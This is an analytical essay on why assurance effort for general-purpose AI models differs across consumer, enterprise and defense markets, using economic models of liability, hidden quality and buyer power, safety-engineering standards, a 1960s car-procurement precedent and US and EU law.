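# Why assurance effort differs across consumer, enterprise and defense AI deployments

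## Assurance, the three markets and the three explanations

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about an AI system, such as that it keeps data secret or that people can rely on its answers. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* notes that the term comes from accountancy. A lender will want someone to check a business's books even if the owner believes they are in order.

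A few developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell general-purpose AI models in three markets. Consumers are members of the public, enterprise customers are organisations that buy under contract, and defense customers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. The underlying model is often much the same, but developers and customers test, certify, monitor and repair it differently in each market, and the reason isn't obvious. The effort they make may depend on how much harm the model could do, on the supplier's legal liability, or on the customer's power to insist. The answer matters to anyone deciding who should get which version of a powerful model. If effort depends on liability, for instance, a version sold where nobody can sue will get little testing from its supplier, however dangerous it is.

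### Evidence and safeguards

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, give the definition of assurance closest to military practice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. An assurance case presents these grounds as a structured argument from evidence to a stated claim, so calling a model "assured" is incomplete unless the claim is specified. The definition covers success as well as safety, and its list of possible harms includes damage to "mission outcomes". A model that refuses an analyst's legitimate request therefore fails by this standard, even though a consumer advocate might approve of the same refusal.

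Assurance effort is the money, staff, time and outside scrutiny that go into producing the evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish assurance from auditing. An audit mostly examines a system's results after release, while assurance also examines the process that produced them, throughout the system's life. Both cost money and yield evidence, so both count as assurance effort.

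A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a refusal or a filter. A version of a model with fewer safeguards may still have been tested as much as other versions, or more. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that they are deployed in top-secret environments. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, says that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is the company's own account, and the same testing may not be enough for a model that refuses less.

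A disputed contract document shows a buyer asking for extra testing and weaker refusals in the same deliverable, even if the document was only a draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the deliverable as covering "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version and then retracted the confirmation, and the Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract.

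Conversely, some deployments have safeguards but little public evidence that they work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms on which the company serves classified networks. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company wrote that this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The red lines are mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The announcement describes these safeguards but contains no evidence that they work, such as results from a team that tried to get past the filters.

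### Five claims in three markets

Assurance attaches to claims, so a comparison of markets has to go claim by claim. Five claims cover most of the concerns about general-purpose models. Data security means information stays with those entitled to it. Availability and reliability mean the service runs and its output is good enough for the job. Resistance to misuse means people cannot easily use the model for harmful or forbidden purposes. User welfare concerns the model's effects on the person using it, including dependence and self-harm. Human control means people can direct, check and stop the system, and make the decisions reserved for them.

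| Claim | Consumer | Enterprise | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | Strangers cannot read a user's conversations | A firm's files stay out of other customers' reach | Sensitive or classified data stays inside the approved network |
| Availability and reliability | The app works, and everyday answers are sound | The service meets agreed uptime, and updates do not break the firm's product | The tool works in a crisis, and operators know its error rates |
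| Resistance to misuse | The public cannot get help with weapons or cyberattacks | Neither staff nor hidden instructions in a document can turn the tool against the firm | Personnel cannot use it for unlawful surveillance, and an enemy cannot manipulate it |
| User welfare | Long conversations do not feed dependence, delusion or self-harm | The tool does not harm employees or the firm's own customers | The tool does not harm service members who lean on it under stress |
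| Human control | An agent does only what its user approved | Agents keep to their permissions and leave a record that staff can check | People make the decisions on force that law or policy reserves for them |

Other papers divide the subject differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI. Its "unintended behaviour" covers both an unreliable answer and a system that pursues the wrong goal. The grid above puts these in separate rows because a buyer may care a great deal about one and hardly at all about the other. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a finer scheme. It reviews about 50 documents and identifies 66 specific needs,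 grouped into 11 categories. These categories include "secure", "effective", "safe" and "human empowered". They also include "equitable" and "interpretable", which have no row of their own in the grid, and that omission matters to, for example, a bank that uses a model to screen applicants.

The grid prevents effort from being added up across rows. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three models had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance is substantial evidence for the grid's cell on data security in defense, but almost none about whether Grok's answers are as reliable as Gemini's or whether either model resists misuse.

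### How one model reaches three kinds of customer

OpenAI sells in all three markets. As a consumer product, ChatGPT is available to any member of the public who opens the app and accepts the company's terms. The person who chooses it is usually the one who uses it, although a child may use what a parent pays for. It can put both users and strangers at risk, such as the victim of a fraud that the model helped to write. Anyone can test the product by typing in questions and publishing the answers, but few people have deeper access. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether the company softened a bad result.

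A company buys access through a cloud contract or a programming interface, which lets its software send requests to the model. Managers, lawyers and security staff choose what to buy. The users are employees or the company's customers, who sometimes don't know which model is answering them. The model can harm the company, its staff or people the company makes decisions about. The company can test its own application and ask the supplier for documents, but many companies lack the expertise to judge a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available). Brundage and colleagues want shared independent audits partly for that reason.

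The military deploys AI through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, and on classified networks. OpenAI announced in February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that it would join the portal, and its product went live on 31 August. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) attributes at least some of the interval to "months of security testing". Much of the work on the portal is office work; a person familiar with OpenAI's side gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. A release from the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, put the portal's users at over 1.3 million after five months. It also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's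 *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

On either military route, officials choose the AI system and personnel use it. On the classified route, the people with the most to lose may instead be those who live near a target or are under surveillance. They cannot inspect anything. Cleared government staff can, and suppliers can to a degree that varies with the contract. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment that embeds company engineers with the military and includes a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not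 know.

### Three explanations, and what would count against them

**Risk** is the probability of a harm times its severity, summed over everyone affected, including people who are not customers. If effort follows risk, the most dangerous cells of the grid should attract the most evidence, whoever is buying. It would count against this explanation if cells with similar potential for harm received very different scrutiny, or if one market spent heavily on a claim with little at stake while neglecting a dangerous one. But nobody measures risk well. A tiny chance of harm to each of several hundred million consumers may add up to more than a larger chance of harm in a small military program, so a defender of the risk explanation can always revise the estimate once the effort is known. To prevent this, the risks have to be ranked before the effort is examined.

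**Liability.** This explanation depends on the share of a harm's cost that the law or a contract makes the supplier pay. In the simplest model, a supplier keeps testing until another test costs more than the losses it saves the supplier. Sustained effort on a claim for which nobody can make the supplier pay would count against this explanation, as would a sharp rise in legal exposure followed by no change in testing. Liability may affect assurance effort and the visible evidence of it differently. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show in court that they took reasonable care, but a report of a known, unrepaired flaw helps the other side, so a legal department may prefer that nobody write it.

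**Buyer power.** A customer has buyer power if it can obtain terms, tests or product changes by threatening to buy elsewhere or to punish refusal. This explanation predicts effort on the claims whose failure would hurt the buyer. It would be weakened if the largest customers got no more than a single subscriber gets, or if a claim got more scrutiny for consumers, who cannot negotiate, than for large buyers who also cared about it and had pressed for that scrutiny. Buyers can use their power to press for looser restrictions rather than more safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic held out for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal.

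These explanations can overlap, and in the consumer and enterprise markets they are hard to tell apart. A consumer's death is a harm that may also lead to a lawsuit, so either risk or liability could explain extra testing afterwards. A large enterprise customer can negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to pay losses from specified legal claims, and in that case the supplier's liability results from buyer power.

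The three explanations predict different things for defense, where the stakes can be extremely high and the buyer is very large, but injured outsiders can seldom make the supplier pay damages. If suppliers do little to support any claim, that favors liability. If they do a lot for every claim, including those that protect only outsiders, that favors risk. If they provide strong evidence for data security and reliability but little about misuse by the customer itself, buyer power looks like the best account.

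The test is less clean than this suggests. The liability explanation concerns the supplier's effort, so extensive testing by the Pentagon's own staff is not evidence against it, and any tally has to record who did the work. Stakes also vary within defense, where some tasks are as routine as filling in a travel form. Comparing the same clerical task in a company and on GenAI.mil is useful because much of the risk stays fixed while the buyer changes, although military travel plans are more sensitive than most. The buyer's power is also limited when there are few suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a migration still under way in September, about six months after the designation.

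### Measuring effort without budgets

Comparing spending per claim and per market would settle the matter directly, but developers rarely publish such figures. Some of the reasons are practical. One round of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, may serve the app, the programming interface and the military version alike, so any division of its cost among them would be arbitrary. Other reasons involve secrecy. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant outsiders access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. In defense, The Intercept had to sue for its 400-odd pages, and many arrived heavily redacted. Each of the 2025 contracts was worth up to $200 million, but that ceiling covers prototypes, briefings and tabletop exercises together, so it can't be treated as a testing budget.

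That leaves indirect measures of effort, of which published tests are the most plentiful. Most of these tests appear in system cards, the reports that developers issue on a model's risks and safeguards. Published tests reflect willingness to publish as much as effort, and they will understate effort in defense, where a thorough test may be classified.

Outside access is harder to fake. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and the audits cost more. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks, added cost and damage to reputation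 as reasons for companies to resist outside review. Kim and colleagues count anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as an outsider, whereas Brundage and colleagues require freedom from commercial and political influence. A Pentagon evaluator could meet the first definition but would struggle to meet the second.

Deadlines for reporting failures are useful because they force somebody to look for failures. The military market may soon have similar duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal that would have the secretary of defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A reporting requirement is weaker evidence than a record of reports filed on time.

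Speed of repair, the time from discovering a failure to fixing it, comes closest to measuring effort directly, since a supplier cannot repair quickly without staff on hand. But it is biased in two ways. It covers only failures that somebody noticed, which favors markets where few people can look for them. A fast fix may also be a new filter that nobody has tested, which adds a safeguard but no assurance.

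## What theory predicts about how much suppliers test

Indirect measures of effort can help to choose between risk, liability and buyer power as explanations only if each one makes a definite prediction. Economists have studied a closely related question for decades, namely how much a firm will spend on avoiding accidents when other people bear part of the harm.

### The precaution model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models a firm that chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}, where q is the probability that somebody sues after an accident and y is the firm's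 assets. A firm that is sued pays the smaller of h and y, because a court can't collect more than the firm has. Whenever q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care.

A simple version of this fits testing. Let e be the units of assurance effort, each costing c. With no effort the product fails with probability p₀, and with effort e it fails with probability p₀/(1+e). Let L be the loss that reaches the supplier, through damages or lost sales. (Shavell's formula has only damages. Adding lost sales lets the same equation cover buyer power.) The supplier minimises

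c·e + p₀·L/(1+e)

and the minimum lies where one more unit of testing costs exactly what it saves, so that c = p₀·L/(1+e)². Solving for e gives

e = √(p₀·L/c) − 1

or zero, if that comes out negative. Suppose p₀ is 4%, c is $100,000 and a failure does $90 million of harm in total. These numbers are invented.

| Loss that reaches the supplier | Effort e | Probability of failure | Cost of testing | Testing plus expected harm to everyone |
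|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million or less | 0 | 4% | $0 | $3.6 million |
| $10 million | 1 | 2% | $100,000 | $1.9 million |
| $40 million | 3 | 1% | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| $90 million | 5 | 0.67% | $500,000 | $1.1 million |

If the supplier's exposure, L, is below c/p₀, it does no testing, even though a failure would do $90 million of harm. Above that threshold, effort grows with the square root of L, so partial liability can bring most of the benefit. Raising L from $10 million to $40 million saves society $700,000, and raising it to the full $90 million saves only another $100,000.

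Lower test costs can also lead a supplier to test more while spending less. If automation cuts the cost of a unit of testing, c, from $100,000 to $25,000, a supplier with $10 million at stake runs three units instead of one, and its spending falls from $100,000 to $75,000. A test budget can therefore shrink while assurance improves, so even public budgets may be a poor guide to it.

Risk, liability and buyer power are then competing explanations of L. L consists of damages under the liability explanation and lost sales under the buyer-power explanation. The risk explanation requires a supplier that acts as if it would bear the whole $90 million itself. It might do so because a regulator insists or, as the equation allows, because its managers care about the people in danger.

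The formula makes two questionable assumptions. It treats testing as if it prevented failures, but testing helps only if the supplier fixes what the tests find. It also assumes that the supplier knows p₀, which nobody knows for a new frontier model. Shavell extends the model to firms that misjudge their risks. A firm that underestimates the harm takes even less care than it would under weak liability alone, and a firm that overestimates the harm takes more.

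### Suppliers who cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only what it has, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the danger and then spend too little on safety.

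In the testing model, a startup that has $10 million in assets and is certain to be sued does one unit of testing, the same as a rich company with a one-in-nine chance of being sued for the full $90 million. The largest AI developers could pay for many individual injuries, but a big enough catastrophe would exceed anyone's assets, and further harm would add nothing to L. As the possible disaster grows, effort should therefore level off if it follows liability but keep rising if it follows risk.

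A negligence rule can soften the problem, because a firm then pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than due care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose courts set due care at five units of testing, which cost $500,000. A supplier that does less is liable as before. With $22.5 million at stake, its best option short of due care is two units, which also costs $500,000 once expected damages are included. With more at stake, it is cheaper to do all five units and owe nothing. Exposure to a quarter of the harm is therefore enough to produce the full effort. Shavell proves a general version of this result. But the rule requires courts to know how much testing is adequate, and for a frontier model that is far from settled.

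In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take efficient care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, a fully insured firm takes no care. The effect of liability also depends on whom victims sue. Pommey (2026) shows that the standard theorem, under which the split of penalties among responsible parties is irrelevant, fails when some of them can't pay. Many people use a frontier model through a small company's app, and a judgment against only that company puts little pressure on the model's developer.

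### Quality that buyers cannot see

The fear of losing sales motivates a supplier to maintain quality only if customers can tell good products from bad ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows that trade can stop entirely when they can't. In his example, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't see quality, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at only 0.75p, so won't pay p. Nobody trades, because this happens at any price.

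The market for AI models hasn't collapsed. Customers can judge speed, price and often the quality of an answer, but they can't easily judge how often a safety filter fails or how a model behaves in the two-hundredth message of a conversation. A supplier that does five units of testing on these hidden attributes pays $500,000 more than a rival that does none, and it can't charge more if customers can't tell the two apart. Akerlof's logic then applies to the hidden attributes, while those that customers can judge keep improving.

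Akerlof lists institutions that counteract hidden quality, and each has a counterpart in AI. Guarantees shift risk to the seller, as an indemnity in an enterprise contract does. Licensing certifies a minimum standard, which resembles the accreditation a model needs before it can run on a military network. Brand names let customers retaliate by buying less in future. This may be the main protection consumers have, but it's weak against harms they don't notice or can't trace to the product. But a developer that sells under one name everywhere could lose enterprise contracts over a consumer scandal.

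Better information also has a limited effect because customers pay only for qualities they want. If a buyer doesn't mind that a model can help defraud strangers, the supplier won't lose the sale over an excellent public test of that weakness.

### Effort follows measurement

Buyers can usually measure only some of what they care about. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for high scores may lead teachers to put less effort into developing those qualities.

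Their formula for the best reward on the measured task has the numerator B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra work on the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks, sometimes to zero even when measurement is perfect. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more.

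Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why commercial construction contracts often include incentives for finishing on time but home remodelling contracts seldom do, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so rewarding speed doesn't lead to shoddy work. Homeowners can't, so they are better off not rewarding speed. An enterprise customer with its own test team resembles the commercial buyer, while a chatbot subscriber is closer to the homeowner.

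The employer in this theory holds back on rewards to protect the unmeasured task, which it values. But a buyer who bears none of the harm to outsiders has no such motive. Suppose a supplier can work on two claims, one about security and availability and the other about harm to outsiders. As before, each claim starts with a 4% probability of failure, and each unit of work costs $100,000. A powerful buyer will take away $40 million of business if security or availability fails, but nobody can make the supplier pay for harm to outsiders. The supplier does three units of work on security and availability and none on harm to outsiders. The probability of failure falls to 1% for the first claim and stays at 4% for the second.

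In this version, outsiders are no worse off than they would be without the buyer. They lose, however, if the supplier has a fixed number of skilled testers. Suppose it has four units of effort and $40 million at stake on each of the two claims. It splits the effort evenly, and each claim fails with probability 1.33%. If the buyer then raises the stakes on security and availability to $160 million, the supplier puts three units there and leaves one for preventing harm to outsiders, the probability of which rises to 2%. Outsiders can also gain, because a single round of red-teaming may uncover both data leaks and dangerous advice. If every test served both claims, the $40 million buyer would bring both probabilities down to 1% without intending to. Real testing is presumably a mixture of tests that serve one claim and tests that serve both, and whether a demanding customer is good for outsiders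 depends a good deal on the proportions.

### Grading effort by severity

Safety engineers have long had standards meant to match effort to risk. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and the required level depends on how much risk a safety function has to remove. For a function in continuous use, level 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 means less than one per 100 million hours. More severe consequences call for a higher level, which requires more rigorous development and checking.

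Aviation's DO-178C sets assurance requirements for software by how much harm a failure could cause, regardless of the customer's bargaining power. Its levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The tests are also stricter at higher levels. For level C, testers must execute every statement in the code. For level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, and someone other than the author has to verify many of the objectives.

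The strictness of these regulations varies with h. Shavell's regulator can't observe how much harm each firm might do, so it must set one standard for all of them. In a numerical example, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for firms that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that could cause more. Liability alone does better than this standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, but the standard does better when they have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance. Varying the standard with h reduces the mismatch if somebody knows what each product will be used for.

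That proviso is a problem for general-purpose AI. An engineer can grade the software in a flight control computer because it does one known job, but the same language model may fill in travel forms and summarise intelligence about a possible target. Grading the model by its worst use adds the cost of level A even to filling in travel forms, while grading it by its typical use leaves the dangerous work under-tested.

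The methods used to assure aviation software don't carry over neatly to AI models either. DO-178C relies on tracing code to written requirements, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace a given weight to a requirement. Testing that executes every statement proves almost nothing about a model, because an ordinary prompt already runs most of the program. A failure rate per hour assumes fairly stable conditions, but people who want to misuse a model search for inputs on which it fails.

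One solution is to grade each deployment, meaning the model together with its users, permitted tasks and safeguards. An access tier could make grading easier by fixing some of these in advance. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits rather than uses, recommend level 1 of their scale for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the companies nearest the state of the art. This treats capability as a proxy for severity, which is reasonable when the worst uses are unknown, but a company's level wouldn't show whether anyone had tested its model for a particular military or medical job.

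### When the US government bought safer cars

A strong buyer can sometimes raise standards for people who have no bargaining power. American carmakers in the early 1960s generally believed that safety depressed sales and that customers wouldn't pay for it. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that they budgeted hardly any money for safety research. In the model's terms, these carmakers had a small L.

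In Public Law 88-515, the U.S. Congress (1964) barred the federal government from buying cars without the safety devices that its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), would prescribe. GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965, for 1967 models. On 9 September 1966, President Johnson signed a safety law covering everyone's cars, which by the Federal Highway Administration's account ended the federal government's unwillingness to tell private companies what to do. The first standards under that law applied to 1968 models, and GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that regulators had essentially adopted them from the earlier government standards.

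GAO also found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966–68 models than in those involving older cars. Government purchasing doesn't explain all of this difference, because the 1966 models came out before the GSA standards took effect and about 30 states had passed seat-belt laws by then. Time's *Autos* attributed General Motors' decision to make six safety features standard on its 1966 cars to pressure from Congress. Time also described the safety features on most 1967 models as an attempt to get ahead of the coming rules. The best-documented spillover is that regulators could copy the government's purchasing standards when they needed standards for the public's cars.

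Even so, the government's power as a customer had limits. Walberg (1968) reported in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* that GSA complained of a shortage of bids and a legal limit of $1,500 per sedan, and was considering compact cars as a result. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to resume setting standards above those for all cars, so by then the purchasing rules had evidently stopped leading the market.

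The 1964 law was also narrow. It covered devices that protect passengers, who were the government's own people, but had no provision for pedestrians. It also exempted vehicles for combat, tactical use and military field training. The public benefited where the government bought much the same product as everyone else and wanted the same protection. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in health and defense. The car precedent is encouraging for claims such as data security, which officials and the public both care about, but much less so for claims about the safety of people who neither buy nor use the system.

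### Predictions for each market

If one set of tests serves all three markets, a powerful buyer in one market can raise effort in the others. Equal effort across the markets would then be weak evidence about whether effort follows risk. Better evidence comes from work that a supplier does for only one market, or from claims that matter to only one kind of customer. The predictions below cover only the supplier's own effort.

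| Explanation | Consumer | Enterprise | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Heavy effort on misuse and user welfare, since small dangers add up over hundreds of millions of users | Effort varies with the task: more for screening loan applicants than for summarising meetings | The most effort on targeting and surveillance, including protection for outsiders; little on travel forms |
| Liability | Effort on injuries that a court can trace to the product, rising after successful lawsuits; little on harms that are diffuse or hard to trace | Effort on the losses that the contract assigns to the supplier, levelling off at any cap on damages | Little effort on any claim, because injured outsiders can seldom make the supplier pay |
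| Buyer power | Effort on what users notice and would leave over, such as outages and poor answers | Data security and reliability for large customers; small ones benefit only where the same tests cover them | Strong effort on data security and reliability; little on harm to outsiders, and weaker refusals if the buyer wants them |

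## What the law requires in each market

The law can lead a supplier to test more by making it pay for harm, which increases L, the loss the supplier bears. It can also require the supplier to test, even if the supplier would never have to pay for harm. In the United States, consumers rely mainly on the threat of lawsuits, while contracts and the customer's own legal duties govern the enterprise market. Defense suppliers have strong protection against lawsuits, and the legal requirements to test military AI apply mostly to government agencies.

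### Consumer products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Software companies have long argued that they sell a service, or a form of expression, rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

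The court kept Google as a defendant, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. If other courts accept that theory, injured users can seek damages from a model's developer even when the app company can't pay. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, and the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The directive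 works through national laws, so a member state that passes its law late can delay the directive's effect there.

These rules give a supplier reasons to test, but a company has to disclose only the evidence it holds, so recording a flaw still carries legal risk. The directive also lets a company escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defense. The defense depends on what science could have found, so a supplier that skipped an available test can't use its own ignorance as an excuse.

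California and New York now have laws specifically for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law is similar, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Both laws mainly require safeguards. SB 243 calls for evidence-based ways of measuring suicidal thoughts and requires operators to report on their protocols to the state from July 2027, but it doesn't require them to show that the protocols prevent harm.

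SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, business operations or technical help. These duties can therefore apply to a model in a companion app but not to the same model at a company's help desk. This fits the risk explanation reasonably well, since people are more likely to confide in a companion than in a help desk, although some will confide in a help desk too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes closer to demanding evidence. It alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in February 2025. Such cases cover only the claims a company chooses to make, so the easiest way to comply is to promise less. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI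 and Meta, to explain how they measure and test the effects of companion chatbots on children, but it set no standard for the tests.

### Enterprise customers

A company that loses money because a model gave it a wrong answer usually has to rely on its contract. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse to award damages outside contract for purely financial losses between businesses, though there are exceptions, such as fraud. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective turbines on supertankers. The turbines had damaged only themselves, and the Court held that the manufacturer owed the ships' operators no duty under product liability, because commercial parties can bargain over such losses through warranties. The EU directive doesn't cover a company's financial losses either, because only individuals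 can claim under it and financial loss alone doesn't count.

Legal duties to outsiders tend to fall on the company that deploys the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, however complicated its model is.

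Banks have a strict duty to test the models they use, but that duty does not extend to their suppliers. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator issued guidance that told banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers, including models they buy. This amounts to full assurance, but the bank is responsible for producing it. A bank that needs the developer's test data must negotiate for it, so the guidance affects the developer only as far as the bank's buying power allows.

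A supplier that handles patient records for an American hospital must itself follow federal security rules and can be penalized for breaking them. Those rules protect the records but don't cover whether the model's medical advice is right. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but intended use depends heavily on the seller's claims. A general-purpose model sold without medical claims usually falls outside that review, even if doctors ask it about their patients.

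Discrimination law can also reach the companies that make hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue the maker of screening software directly, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That theory may not cover a developer whose general-purpose model summarises CVs for a recruiter, because the developer is further removed from the hiring decision.

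The EU's AI Act is the nearest civilian counterpart to the graded standards used in aviation. It lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security. For most listed uses, providers assess their own compliance. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

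Even then, the developer of a general-purpose model may avoid most of these duties. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider under the Act. The original supplier must help by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave a bank having to prove the accuracy of a model it can't inspect.

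### Military suppliers

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created the government contractor defense. A supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The case arose from a 1983 Marine helicopter crash off the coast of Virginia, in which the co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure.

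The government contractor defense fits commercial AI awkwardly. In Boyle v. United Technologies, the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. It said the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens on such a helicopter, so the supplier gets no protection. A standard AI model bought through a portal resembles the stock helicopter. A special version whose refusal rates the Pentagon chose is closer to the military helicopter in Boyle, so the defense may be strongest where the customer has asked for weaker safeguards. Even there, it's unclear what would count as a "reasonably precise" specification for a system whose behaviour comes from training. Courts do not appear to have applied the defense to a language model yet.

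The condition about warnings also affects testing, because it covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about. A supplier keeps its protection if it tests thoroughly and reports what it finds, but also if it never looks for dangers and has none to report. A civilian manufacturer, by contrast, can be liable for failing to look for an obvious danger.

Victims can seldom sue the government instead. Federal law preserves its immunity for combat activities in wartime and for injuries in foreign countries, and service members generally can't sue it over injuries arising from their service. Shavell's q, the probability of a lawsuit, is close to zero for someone living near a target abroad.

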